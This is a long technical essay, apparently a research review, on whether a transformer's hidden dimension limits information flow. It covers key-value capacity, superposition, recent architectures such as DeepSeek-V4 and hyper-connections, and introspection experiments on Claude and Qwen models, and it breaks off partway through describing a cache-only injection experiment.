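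In GPT-3, each layer's keys and values have 24,576 numbers per position, twice the hidden dimension. They can't hold more information than the 12,288 numbers they are computed from, but they don't have to hold much less. The values alone have 12,288 numbers across all 96 heads. If the value matrices together lost nothing, and every head gave its full attention to the same position, a later position could receive the entire rescaled vector. This supports Janus's view that values could in principle make nearly everything in an earlier vector available later, at least in designs whose values are as wide as the stream. But a position that received the whole vector this way couldn't read from any other position in that layer.

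### Three cuts through the grid

You can find out whether d limits the whole model by drawing a line through the grid of positions and layers and counting the numbers that cross it. The table gives these counts for Gemma 3 4B.

| Where the line runs | Formula | Numbers that cross it |
|---|---|---|
| Around one position at one layer | d | 2,560 |
| Across one layer, for T positions | T × d | 2,560,000 for 1,000 tokens |
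| Just after the first token, through all layers | 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension | 69,632 |

Qasim and colleagues showed that the vectors the horizontal line crosses are enough to predict the next token. Each token has d numbers at that line, so the total grows with the length of the text.

The vertical line separates "Fido" from everything after it. Within a pass through the model, information about "Fido" can reach later positions only through its keys and values. These contain 27 times as many numbers as one residual stream vector, and 192 times as many in GPT-3. Each additional token adds the same number of keys and values.

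A token can pass more than d numbers to later positions because each layer computes its keys and values from a different version of the residual stream. If layer 20 removes information from the stream, later positions may still retrieve it from the keys and values of layers 1 to 20.

These counts are upper limits, and the actual information content can be far smaller. Neighboring layers have similar vectors, so their keys and values repeat much of the same information. At the first position, all 69,632 numbers depend on a single token. Gemma's vocabulary has about 262,000 entries, so 18 bits are enough to identify that token.

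The hidden dimension therefore limits each point in the grid but not the network as a whole, because information that doesn't fit through one point can go through many others. The final vector at the last position does have to carry everything the model uses for its next prediction, but that prediction is only a choice among the tokens in the vocabulary.

### More features than dimensions

A vector of d numbers allows only d mutually perpendicular directions, but a model can represent more than d features if their directions overlap somewhat. Researchers call this superposition.

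A model could represent three features, A, B and C, in two dimensions as arrows of length one, with 120 degrees between any two. The dot product of two different arrows is then −0.5. The model adds up the arrows of the active features. To read a feature, it takes the dot product of that sum with the feature's arrow and sets negative results to zero, as many neurons do.

| Active features | Dot products with A, B, C | After setting negatives to zero |
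|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one active feature, the reading is perfect. With two, the model recovers the right ones at only half their strength. With all three, the arrows cancel and nothing is left. Superposition therefore works well when features are sparse, meaning few are active at the same time.

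Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that small networks can learn to store more features than they have dimensions. They trained networks to store five features of varying importance in two dimensions. When the features were often active together, the network kept the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When the features were sparse enough, it stored all five and used a nonlinear step to filter out the interference between them.

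In a large model the overlaps can be much smaller. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) explains that when there are many more directions than dimensions (d), the largest overlap between any two directions is at least about 1/√d. For GPT-3's 12,288 dimensions, this minimum is about 0.009. A perfectly even arrangement with overlaps this small can have at most about 75 million directions, which is over 6,000 times the number of dimensions.

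Only a small fraction of these features can be active in one vector at once. If k other features are active at strength 1, and their overlaps with the feature being read have random signs, the typical error in the reading is about √(k/d). In GPT-3, this is 0.09 with 100 other active features, 0.29 with 1,000, and 0.90 with 10,000, which is nearly as large as the signal. So a model can have a huge number of features, but the hidden dimension limits how many one vector can combine.

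### How much text fits in one vector?

You can also measure capacity in bits. If each of the d numbers has b bits, a vector can store at most d × b bits. Identifying one token from a vocabulary of V entries takes up to log₂ V bits, so the vector can identify at most

d × b / log₂ V

arbitrary tokens. Llama 3.1 8B has a hidden dimension of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 128,256, which gives about 3,860 tokens with 16-bit numbers.

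In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025), Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues tested how much of this capacity a model can use. They placed one extra input vector before a text and adjusted it by gradient descent to make the model predict the text. They trained a separate vector for each text and kept the model's weights fixed. They counted a text as stored if the model correctly predicted at least 99 percent of its tokens, each from the vector and the correct tokens before it.

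| Model | Hidden dimension | Longest book excerpt (tokens) | Longest random-word text (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 768 | 80 | 65 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2,048 | 160 | 139 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2,048 | 512 | 316 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 1,568 | 792 |

Llama 3.1 8B did equally well on fan fiction published after its training, so the models hadn't simply memorized the books. Random words were harder because the model can't guess any of them from the context, so the vector has to supply more information per token. For each Llama model, the total information the vector supplied was about the same for books and random words. The amount of text that could be stored grew almost in proportion to the number of vectors. With 16 vectors, Llama 3.2 1B reproduced 7,168 tokens.

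Width alone doesn't explain these results. Pythia 1.4B and Llama 3.2 1B have vectors of the same width, but the Llama model could use its vector to reproduce a book excerpt about three times as long. Kuratov and colleagues suggest that better training is part of the reason.

None of the models came close to the theoretical limit. In Llama 3.1 8B, the vector allowed the model to predict about 1,090 more tokens of a book correctly than it could without it, or 28 percent of the 3,860 that the formula gives as the maximum. That percentage overstates how full the vector was, because the formula assumes that every token takes 17 bits, while ordinary text is much more predictable. By the researchers' measure, the vector supplied about 4,900 bits, or 7 percent of its 65,536.

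The experiment shows that a model can decode a great deal from one vector, but not that it ever stores that much in one during normal operation. Each vector came from a separate search for its text, whereas a layer has to produce a useful vector in one step for any text.

Reproducing a text in order is also easier than using what it says. At each step the model has the preceding words, which identify its place in the text. To answer a question, it would have to find one fact among 1,500 tokens without those words to guide it. The follow-up study *Progressive Cramming* (2026) found that models perform worse on other tasks when they work from such vectors. In some models, the vectors also attracted attention in the same layers as the special start token, but the study concluded that this was a symptom of the cramming and didn't cause the worse performance.

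### Does every text leave a different vector?

In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that two different prompts almost never give the same final vector at the last position, so they describe language models as lossless.

The proof treats the distance between the two prompts' final vectors as a function of the model's weights. Because transformers consist of a certain kind of smooth operation, this distance is either zero for all possible weights or zero only for a vanishingly thin set of them. One setting of the weights that separates the two prompts is enough to rule out the first case, and the proof constructs one by having a head attend almost entirely to the first token that differs. Random starting weights have probability zero of falling in the thin set, and the proof shows that ordinary training doesn't move them into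 it.

But almost nothing about width follows from this argument, because it relies on the entries of a vector being exact real numbers. A single exact real number could identify any text. If each token in a vocabulary of 100,000 has a five-digit code, you can write a text's codes one after another behind a decimal point, and different texts of the same length will give different numbers. But to look up the 500th token, you would need the number to 2,500 decimal places.

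Real models round their numbers, which changes the result for long texts. A vector of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each can take at most 2^65,536 different values. Llama 3.1 accepts texts of up to 128,000 tokens, and its vocabulary allows about 2^67,900 sequences of just 4,000 tokens, so some of these must share a final vector. Almost all of these sequences are gibberish, and the texts people write might all have distinct final vectors, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this once the vectors are rounded.

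Nikolaou and colleagues also compared the vectors for 100,000 real text samples, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two that were the same. In the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the closest pair was 0.62 apart, far above their threshold of one millionth. This makes accidental matches between ordinary texts unlikely, but it doesn't show whether a later part of the model could use the differences.

Their method for recovering a prompt needs the vectors at every position in one layer, or T × d numbers, rather than just the final vector. The vector at position 1 depends only on the first token, so the method tries candidate tokens until one produces the right vector. It then keeps that token and repeats the search at each later position. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from GPT-2 small in an average of 28 seconds per prompt. The researchers leave efficient recovery from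 only the final vector to future work.

They argue that if a probe, a small decoder trained on a model's vectors, fails to find something about the input, it can't be because the information is missing. That may be true, but the next layer reads the vector through matrices much like a probe's, so it can make little use of information that only an exhaustive search can extract. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) therefore uses a more practical standard, counting a model as invertible if people can actually find a function that recovers the input.

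### When one layer has too little room

Width provably limits a transformer on some tasks. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) studies prompts that list n facts such as "the mother of John is Helen" and n facts such as "Helen is a doctor", then ask for the profession of John's mother. If g gives each person's mother and f gives each person's profession, the answer is f(g(John)). A single attention layer has to produce this answer at the token "John".

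Let H be the number of heads, h the head dimension and p the number of bits per number. The theorem states that the layer must get some of these questions wrong if

H(h + 1)p < n log₂ n

The paper writes d instead of h and calls it the embedding dimension, but in the proof d is the length of one head's result. In the standard design, H × h equals the hidden dimension, so the left side is only slightly more than the number of bits in one residual stream vector.

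The proof involves three imaginary people. Faye knows all the professions, Grace knows all the mothers, and Xavier has to answer the question about John. Faye and Grace can each send Xavier one message but can't talk to each other. Grace can send just "Helen". Faye doesn't know that the question will be about Helen, so she has to send enough for Xavier to look up anyone's profession.

With four people and four professions, there are 4⁴ = 256 possible lists, which take 8 bits to tell apart. If Faye sends only 7 bits, she has 128 possible messages, so at least two lists must share a message. Those lists give different professions for at least one person, and if that person is John's mother, Xavier can't know which profession is right. With n people and n professions, Faye needs n log₂ n bits.

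An attention layer could do Faye's job with a short message. One head's result at "John" is

(F + G + X) / (F′ + G′ + X′)

where F is the sum of the values at Faye's tokens, each multiplied by the exponential of its score, and F′ is the sum of those exponentials. The other letters stand for the same sums over Grace's and Xavier's tokens. F has h numbers and F′ is one number, so Faye would have to send only H(h + 1)p bits for all the heads. If the layer always answered correctly, Xavier could use it to do the same with too few bits, which is impossible.

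For a layer of GPT-3's size with 16-bit numbers, the left side is 96 × 129 × 16 = 198,144 bits. The layer must therefore make mistakes once n exceeds about 14,400. With n = 20,000, the right side is about 285,750 bits, and the theorem implies an error rate of at least 10 percent, averaged over random lists and questions.

The limit arises because the layer has to read the professions before "John" has any information about Helen. A second layer can avoid this problem, because the first can bring "Helen" to "John" and the second can then query only Helen's profession, which takes about 14 bits instead of 285,750. In a real text, further layers may have to combine the words of each fact first. Peng and colleagues point out that even a simple question such as "where was Einstein born?" can be too much for one layer if the answer has to appear at the last token, which doesn't yet have the name.

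They acknowledge that the proof doesn't extend to several layers. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) does give a limit for decoder-only models with L layers, on a task that requires L functions in sequence. It applies when

Hdp ≤ n^(2^(−4L))

Even if d is 128, as in GPT-3's attention heads, a two-layer model would reach this limit only with more than 10^1,300 items. The result matters for theory because it doesn't rely on any unproven conjecture, but it doesn't limit the width of real models in practice.

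A chain of thought helps for the same reason as a second layer. Once the model has written "John's mother is Helen", the next positions can form a query about Helen. Peng and colleagues also prove that, for long chains of functions, the number of written steps a single layer needs grows at least in proportion to √(n/(Hhp)). For GPT-3's sizes and the constant in their proof, this bound requires more than one step only when n is above roughly 2 billion.

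### Does a wider model predict better?

If superposition causes interference, a wider model should have less interference and make better predictions. Liu and colleagues tested this with a small network that compresses the strengths of up to 10,240 features into m numbers and then reconstructs them. They controlled the amount of superposition with a training setting that either shrinks the features' vectors or pushes them towards length one.

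With little superposition, the network stored only the most common features. Its loss came from the ones it left out, so the benefit of extra width depended on how common those were. With strong superposition, the network stored all the features and its loss came from their overlaps. Squared overlaps shrink in proportion to 1/m, where m is the width, so doubling the width halved the loss unless a few features were much more common than the rest.

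The researchers then looked at four families of language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and split the loss into two parts:

loss = C / m^a + remainder

Here m is the hidden dimension, and the remainder includes the uncertainty of language itself, which a larger width can't remove. The best fit for a was 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the value of 1 expected from the small network. At a = 0.91, doubling the width would remove almost half of the first part.

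This is suggestive, but wider models in these families also tend to have more layers, so the fit can't separate the effects of width and depth. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and expect depth to matter more above 70 billion parameters, where developers have mostly added layers. They also found that the average squared overlap between token vectors in the unembedding shrinks roughly as 1/m, but random vectors would show the same pattern.

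The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) raises the related objection that the measurements concern the unembedding, and that a matching exponent doesn't show that interference causes the loss in the rest of the network. A stronger test would be to change the width or the feature frequencies and check whether the change in interference predicts the change in loss.

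## Is the hidden dimension the narrowest point in current models?

Janus's claim that the hidden dimension is the bottleneck of both streams depends on the post's further claim that queries, keys and values are all about as large as the residual stream. In most of the current open models compared below, the values are much narrower than the hidden dimension, so the key-value stream has a tighter limit of its own.

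### How much one position can offer

In GPT-3, a layer's values have the same combined width as the stream. The table extends the comparison to newer models. Qasim and colleagues list the sizes of the small models, and the *DeepSeek-V4* report gives those of two large models from 2026, Flash (284 billion parameters) and Pro (1.6 trillion).

| Model | d | Key-value heads × head dimension | Value width per layer | Share of d |
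|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 12,288 | 96 × 128 | 12,288 | 100% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1,024 | 8 × 128 | 1,024 | 100% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2,560 | 4 × 256 | 1,024 | 40% |
| SmolLM2-135M | 576 | 3 × 64 | 192 | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1,536 | 2 × 128 | 256 | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 896 | 2 × 64 | 128 | 14% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 4,096 | 1 × 512 | 512 | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 7,168 | 1 × 512 | 512 | 7% |

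The keys are as wide as the values in all of these models. Janus's statement fits GPT-3 and Qwen3-0.6B, but the values in the other models are at most 40 percent as wide as the stream, and the ratio is smallest in the largest of the newer models.

In the small models, the difference comes from grouped-query attention. Suppose a layer with d = 4,096 has 32 query heads of 128 numbers each but only 8 key-value heads, a number that *DeepSeek-V4* describes as common. Each key-value head then serves four query heads. If all 32 query heads read from the same position, they receive only 8 different vectors, or 1,024 numbers, but they can receive 32 different vectors, or 4,096 numbers, if they read from different positions. Grouping therefore limits what one position can send in one layer to a quarter of d, but the position that reads can still receive as much in total as it could without grouping.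 A position can also send more over several layers, because each layer has its own value matrices, which can pick out different directions.

DeepSeek's earlier models used multi-head latent attention instead, in which each head rebuilds its key and value from one short cached vector, c. For the values, with learned matrices W_C and W_U:

c(j) = W_C x(j)

v(j) = W_U c(j)

If c has 512 numbers and 128 heads each rebuild a value of 128 numbers from it, the layer's values contain 16,384 numbers in total. But these can vary in at most 512 independent ways, because they all depend on c. Qasim and colleagues cite a 93 percent reduction in memory for DeepSeek-V2.

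*DeepSeek-V4* describes a simpler design in which every head uses the same 512 numbers directly, as both key and value. Flash computes all its queries from a compressed vector of 1,024 numbers, so in content they are also narrower than the stream. It expands that vector into 64 query heads of 512 numbers each, or 32,768 in total, which is eight times d.

V4 also merges the entries of neighboring tokens. Some layers combine every 4 tokens' entries into one, using a learned weighted average, and others combine every 128. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) counts 21 layers in Flash that select from the 4-token entries and 20 that read the 128-token entries. Each token's average share is therefore 128 numbers in each of the 21 layers and 4 in each of the 20, or 2,768 in total. The short extra keys that the model uses to select entries bring the total to 3,440.

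That is less than the 4,096 numbers of a single vector entering a layer, even though it covers every layer. In Gemma 3 4B, the keys and values of one token contain 27 times as many numbers as such a vector. The figure for Flash is an average, and an important token can take up most of a merged entry because the weights are learned. Flash also keeps a separate entry for each of the last 128 tokens in all 43 layers, so nearby positions can read up to 22,016 numbers about a token and pass some of them on.

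*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a successor to V4-Flash, released in September 2026, with an even smaller long-range cache of 890 bytes per token. Several layers share the same entries, and the model stores most of them with 4 bits per number. The cache still holds about 7,100 bits per token, some 400 times what a sampled token can carry. The new model did better overall than V4-Flash with a quarter of the long-range cache. It is also nearly twice as large, and its developers trained it on more data, so the comparison shows that a strong model can work with such a narrow channel, but not that narrowing the channel does not hurt performance.

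### Narrow points inside a head

The head dimension limits the information that determines where a head reads. In Gemma 3 4B, the query-key circuit W_Qᵀ W_K is a 2,560 × 2,560 matrix. Its rank is at most 256 because each query and key has 256 numbers, so the head can compare two positions along at most 256 directions. Anything at the earlier position that lies outside those directions can't affect the score.

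Qasim and colleagues measured how much of this capacity the heads use. They used a standard decomposition to split the matrix into separate comparisons, each with a strength σ. They then counted how many of the strongest comparisons they needed to reach 90 percent of the matrix's energy, which is the sum of the σ² values. The average was 21 of 64 in SmolLM2-135M, 20 of 64 in Qwen2.5-0.5B and 70 of 256 in Gemma 3 4B, or about a third of the head dimension. Three of the 136 heads they counted in Gemma needed ten or fewer.

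The models broke down when the researchers tried to remove this seemingly spare room. Cutting the key and value projections of the two smaller models from rank 64 to rank 32 kept more than 95 percent of the energy, but at most 15 percent of the generated tokens then matched the original output.

Counting matching tokens is a harsh test, because one changed token can change all the text after it. But the models' predictions also changed drastically, with a gap of 10.9 by the measure used earlier to compare two distributions. The better explanation is that energy is a poor guide to what a model needs. Energy depends only on the weights, so a weak comparison can still be decisive if the residual stream has a large component in that direction. The energy measurement also left out the rotation for position and covered only the matching rule, while the cut affected the values too.

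The researchers also didn't retrain the models after the cut. Their result shows that these finished models depend on the dimensions they have, but a model trained with fewer might do just as well. DeepSeek's models are trained with compressed keys and values from the start.

A small experiment suggests the same thing. Kerce and Fox (2026), in *The Dual-Stream Transformer*, trained models with a fixed width of 512 and between 4 and 16 heads. Using more heads with narrower queries and values lowered the loss slightly, from 2.86 with a head dimension of 128 to 2.80 with a head dimension of 32, at least in these six-layer models trained on school materials.

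Softmax averaging is another narrow point, even in models with wide values, because it leaves each head with a single vector of h numbers. A head that gives equal weight to the values (1, 0) and (0, 1) returns (0.5, 0.5), the same result as for two positions that both have the value (0.5, 0.5). The capacity proof for a single attention layer depends on this limit. A model can lose less information by concentrating each head's weight on one position or by using different heads for different positions.

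### Routes that windows and sparse layers close

The count of possible routes through a transformer was based on the assumption that every layer can read from every earlier position. In Gemma 3 4B, only the 5 full-attention layers can do this, because the other 29 have windows of 1,024 tokens, including the current one.

Only five layers therefore let a position read directly from a token 5,000 places back. Together, that token's keys and values in those layers contain 10,240 numbers, four times d. In the sliding-window layers, information moves at most 1,023 positions per read, so it needs at least five reads in five different layers, and at each intermediate position it shares the residual vector with everything else stored there.

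The selective layers in DeepSeek-V4 choose which merged entries to read based on their content. A small scoring step compares the current position with every merged entry and keeps the best 512 in Flash, or 1,024 in Pro. In a million-token text, Flash keeps about 0.2 percent of the entries. This reduces blending, because the softmax averages far fewer values, but the layer can't read anything the scoring step missed. The heavily merged layers still read the whole text, with a million tokens merged into about 7,800 entries.

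Long relays through the windows seem to contribute little. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* explains that restoring the recent entries exactly after discarding them would require processing one window of tokens per layer, because each layer can draw on information from one window further back. For V4-Flash, that is 43 × 128 = 5,504 tokens. In V4.1, the developers reprocess only one window and report a negligible loss in performance. The long-range cache remains available during this step, so the result suggests that the model gets most distant information by reading it directly, not that this information is unimportant.

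V4.1 closes another set of routes. In its upper 20 layers, the long-range keys and values all come from the output of layer 20, although each layer that produces new ones uses its own matrices to compute them. If the model works something out in layer 30 while reading a document, a later position outside the local window can't read that result directly in any layer. For most of the prompt, the model doesn't run the upper layers in full, which cuts the work of reading it almost in half. DeepSeek reports performance comparable to a baseline without this design. This fits He and colleagues' finding that small models can do without contextual values in their last layers, although V4.1 still supplies context from the middle of the model.

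Some models go further and use linear attention, which replaces the growing list of keys and values with a fixed-size state that the model updates at each token. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes a design from the developers of the Kimi models that uses three linear-attention layers for every layer with ordinary long-range attention. In the linear layers, the capacity of the horizontal stream no longer grows with the text.

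### Making the residual stream wider

If d were a serious limit on the vertical stream, a wider stream should help even when the layers themselves stay the same size. *Hyper-Connections* (2024) introduced a way to test this. The model copies the embedding n times, which gives it n parallel residual streams of d numbers each. It combines them into one vector whenever a layer needs an input, and adds them up after the last layer. With X for the n streams at one position, each step becomes

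X ← B X + C F(A X)

Here F is the attention or MLP step. The n numbers in A determine how much the step reads from each stream, and the n numbers in C determine how much of the output goes to each. B is an n × n matrix that mixes the streams.

A second stream can reduce interference. In the earlier example, the messages 3u and 2w overlapped slightly, so a part that read along u got 3.2 instead of 3. If the model wrote 3u to one stream and 2w to the other, a later layer that read only the first stream along u would get exactly 3 from these messages.

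Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *mHC*, tested four parallel streams in models with 27 billion parameters. The original version was unstable. Nothing restricts B, so repeated mixing can make the vectors longer and longer, and in their worst case it could amplify a signal about 3,000 times. The researchers, at DeepSeek, fixed this by requiring the entries of B to be non-negative and every row and column to sum to 1. For two streams, such a matrix could be

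B = [0.9, 0.1; 0.1, 0.9]

Each stream keeps 90 percent of its content and takes 10 percent from the other, so their total stays the same. In the 27-billion-parameter model, this reduced the largest amplification to about 1.6. The ideal value is 1, but the software meets the requirement only approximately.

| Test | Standard stream | Four streams, original | Four streams, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|
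| BBH (reasoning) | 43.8 | 48.9 | 51.0 |
| GSM8K (school math) | 46.7 | 53.2 | 53.8 |
| MATH (harder math) | 22.0 | 26.4 | 26.0 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 59.0 | 63.0 | 63.4 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 73.7 | 74.3 | 74.7 |

The constrained version also reduced the training loss by 0.021. It adds little calculation because the attention and MLP steps still work with vectors of the original size, d, as *Hyperloop Transformers* (2026) points out. Most of the overhead comes from moving data. Without optimization, maintaining four streams requires reading and writing about 34d numbers per step instead of 3d. Special software kept the increase in training time to 6.7 percent. DeepSeek-V4 uses this design, so V4-Pro's residual stream has 28,672 numbers at each position, 56 times as many as the key-value entry that a layer passes to later positions.

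These results are the best evidence here that width limits the vertical stream, because predictions improved when the stream could hold more, even though the layers stayed the same size. But some of the improvement may come from how earlier outputs are weighted rather than from the extra room. A, B and C only weight and mix whole vectors, so each stream is a weighted sum of the embedding and the outputs of earlier layers, whereas an ordinary residual stream gives all of these the same weight.

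Xie and colleagues also tested the original version with only the mixing matrix B learned. Every layer read the average of the streams and wrote the same output to all of them, so the streams could differ only in how strongly they weighted earlier outputs. This version still reduced loss by 0.022, compared with 0.027 for the full version. Better weighting of earlier layers' outputs may therefore account for much of the gain.

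The constraint on B also means some of the extra room can disappear with depth. With the matrix above, the difference between the two streams shrinks by a fifth at each step, so about 11 percent of it is left after ten steps. To keep separate messages for longer, the model has to learn a B that mixes the streams less or just swaps them.

### Letting layers choose what to read

A more direct way to change the weighting is to let each layer attend to the outputs of earlier layers. The Kimi team calls this Attention Residuals. They use it to counter dilution, in which each layer's share of the stream shrinks as the stream grows.

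Let o(0) be the embedding and o(i) the output of the i-th attention or MLP step at the same position. *Depth Memory* (2026) gives the input to step l as

input(l) = weight(l, 0) o(0) + … + weight(l, l − 1) o(l − 1)

The weights come from a softmax, as in ordinary attention. Each earlier output's score is the dot product of the normalized output with a learned query q(l). Normalization prevents outputs from getting larger weights just because their vectors are longer. The weights can vary from token to token because the outputs do, even though the query is the same for every token.

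In an 80-layer model, the last of the 160 steps can choose from 160 separate vectors: the embedding and 159 earlier outputs. An ordinary stream would already have added them together. But the step still receives only a weighted average of these vectors, which contains d numbers. The design therefore relieves the limit on what the stream can store without widening the input to each layer. If it helps mainly by preventing dilution, its success would be little evidence about whether d is too small.

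The main drawback is again memory use. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) notes that the full version has to keep every earlier output at full width. The usual compromise is to group steps into blocks and store one sum per block. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes an 80-billion-parameter model that uses blocks of eight steps, or four ordinary layers. A simple implementation of the full version would triple the number of vectors stored for training, and the developers avoid this by recomputing the attention outputs when needed.

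Zhang (2026) points out in *Residual Stream Duality in Modern Transformer Architectures* that this is the same operation as sliding-window attention, but over layers instead of tokens. Zhang argues against using it by default. The computation grows with the square of the number of layers, and developers who split a model across many chips must send the earlier outputs between them, almost like a second KV cache. Existing hardware and software handle windows over tokens well. Zhang prefers either such a window or a direct change to the residual addition, both of which Zhang had proposed earlier. Zhang's argument is about efficiency and leaves open how much a model gains from choosing among its earlier layers.

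### Wide at both ends, narrow in the middle

*Variable-Width Transformers* (Wu, Sieberling and colleagues, 2026) tests the opposite change, making some layers narrower. It compares several shapes with the same number of layers and parameters. At 500 million parameters, models with wide early and late layers and a narrow middle did best. The researchers had expected models that were widest in the middle to do best.

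In their standard recipe, the narrowest layer is three-quarters of the way up and has 30 percent of the usual width. In a 40-layer model with 2 billion parameters and a usual width of 1,600, layer 30 works with only 480 numbers. To keep the number of parameters the same, the layers at both ends have to be almost twice as wide as usual. The residual stream is as wide as the widest layer. Each narrower layer reads and writes only part of it, and the rest bypasses that layer unchanged.

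The varying-width model had a lower loss than a constant-width model at every size from 200 million to 3 billion parameters, by 0.016 to 0.039. The researchers estimate from fitted curves that their design could match the 2-billion-parameter constant-width model with 22 percent less training computation and a 15 percent smaller KV cache. The cache is smaller because its size depends on the average layer width, while the number of parameters depends roughly on the average of the squared widths. For example, two layers with widths of 600 and 1,400 have about as many parameters as two with widths of 1,077, but their average width is 1,000.

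To test whether the bypass matters, Wu and colleagues tried two alternatives at 500 million parameters. Both discard the numbers that don't fit into a narrower layer, so later layers receive only the ones that do. For each alternative, they report the best result from several settings.

| How the model widens again after the narrow layers | Loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Constant width throughout | 3.138 |
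| Bring back the numbers that bypassed them | 3.099 |
| Fill the extra places with zeros | 3.124 |
| Compute the extra numbers with a trained matrix | 3.150 |

The version with zeros has no bypass, yet it did slightly better than the constant-width model, which suggests that ordinary models have spare room in their middle layers. Adding the bypass reduced the loss by another 0.025, so carrying more numbers than a narrow layer can process also helps. The hyper-connection results are consistent with this, so a model may benefit from a wide stream even if many of its layers need only a narrow input.

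Varying layer width is difficult in practice because software for training and running large models assumes that all layers have the same width. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that it would require specially optimized code for many different shapes. They aren't calling for immediate adoption, and none of their models had more than 3 billion parameters.

They also examined how evenly the models use the directions of the residual stream. In the middle layers of the constant-width model, nearly all the variation between vectors was in very few directions, while the variable-width model spread it more evenly. A few very long vectors can dominate such a measure, so this concentration doesn't necessarily mean that the other directions are unused. In Qasim and colleagues' rank experiment, removing directions with less than 5 percent of the energy was enough to ruin the output.

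## Can a model use the key-value stream to report on its own earlier states?

Janus's post argues that a model can, at least in principle, use the key-value stream to report on its own earlier states. Later positions read keys and values that the model computed from its earlier internal states, so information about those states can reach the position where the model answers a question about them. Janus concludes that the architecture does not prevent language models from introspecting on what they did while reading or writing past tokens.

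The argument holds, although later positions can use a layer's results only in higher layers. But it shows only that information about earlier states can reach later positions. Janus treats it as a separate question whether a trained model uses that information to describe itself.

Models use stored results. *Models Take Notes at Prefill* (2026) tested what happens when one detail in a prompt changes after the model has processed it. Updating only the keys and values of the changed words had little effect on the model's decision, because the model had already stored its conclusion at later tokens, such as punctuation marks and line breaks. But using a stored result doesn't mean the model can report on it. A head that fetches "plays basketball" from "Jordan" uses an earlier state, but the model may be unable to say anything about that state.

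A correct answer about an earlier state isn't enough evidence either. The text and the weights normally determine the keys and values, so a model could work out the answer from the text. To rule this out, researchers have to change an earlier state without changing the text and check whether the model's report changes.

Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four conditions for calling a report introspective:

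- It must be accurate.
- It must depend causally on the state it describes.
- This influence must be internal, so the model can't just infer the state from what it has already written.
- The model must represent the fact that it is in that state. If an injected "love" vector only pushes the model to complete "I am thinking about" with "love", that doesn't count.

Lindsey did not test the last condition directly.

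### Injecting a concept

Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, tested nine Claude models using a method called concept injection. To get a vector for "bread", for example, Lindsey recorded the residual stream just before the model answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. Lindsey then told the models that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into their activations and asked whether they detected one. In some trials, Lindsey added a concept vector to the residual stream at one layer, from just before the question until the end of the answer.

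Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, detecting the injection and naming the concept in about 20 percent of trials when Lindsey used the best injection strength and a layer about two-thirds of the way up. None of the nine models reported an injection in 100 trials without one. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before naming the concept, so it couldn't have detected the injection by first reading the concept in its own answer.

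In some answers, the model also described the injected thought as unnatural or claimed an emotional reaction to it. Lindsey warns that the model may have made up these details, and the experiment provides no way to check them.

This test provides little evidence about whether the model can report on its earlier states, because the vector was still present at the positions where the model wrote its answer. The model could have responded to its current state without reading anything from earlier positions.

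### Disowning a word

Another of Lindsey's experiments does test what the model reports about its past. The model reads a sentence and has to say the first word that comes to mind, but the researcher fills in its reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When asked whether it meant to say this, the model usually says it was an accident. If Lindsey injects the "bread" vector at the tokens of the earlier sentence, the model more often says that it meant to say "bread", and may invent a reason.

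Lindsey ran this test on 50 pairs of sentences and words, and the effect was strongest in Opus 4 and 4.1. Injecting the vector after the filled-in word did not have a similar effect. Lindsey also injected vectors for unrelated words to check whether the effect depended on the matching concept or would follow any disturbance.

The text was the same with and without the injection, and the injection covered only earlier tokens, so its effect must have reached the answer through the keys and values. The answer therefore depended on an earlier state, but its report was false, because the model had not chosen the word.

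Lindsey suggests a fairly simple mechanism, in which an attention head's query represents the word in the reply and the keys at earlier positions represent what the model was likely to say. A good match would make the word seem intended. The most effective layer was slightly over halfway through the model. The layer that worked best in the first experiment had no effect here, so the two tests probably rely on different mechanisms.

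*From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) studied how models recognize their own text without any injection. Llama 3.1 70B made more confident predictions when it read its own replies than when it read other models' replies. The version without post-training, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, showed no such difference. Post-trained models could also say whether someone else had filled in their reply, but they used a separate mechanism that became active only just before the judgment. The model therefore seems to work out its judgment when it needs it, possibly from earlier keys and values, rather than look up one it has already stored.

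### Changing only the cache

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues designed an experiment in which the injection can affect the answer only through the KV cache. They used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model with 64 layers, and followed these steps:

1. The model processes a fixed first message and a fixed reply. While it computes their keys and values, the researchers add a concept vector to the residual stream in layers 21 to 42.
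2. They remove the vector but keep the cache.
3. They add a second message asking whether the model detects an injected thought in its previous message, and begin the reply with "The answer is".
4. They read the probability that the next word is "yes".

The model writes nothing while the vector is present, and the text is identical with and without the injection.

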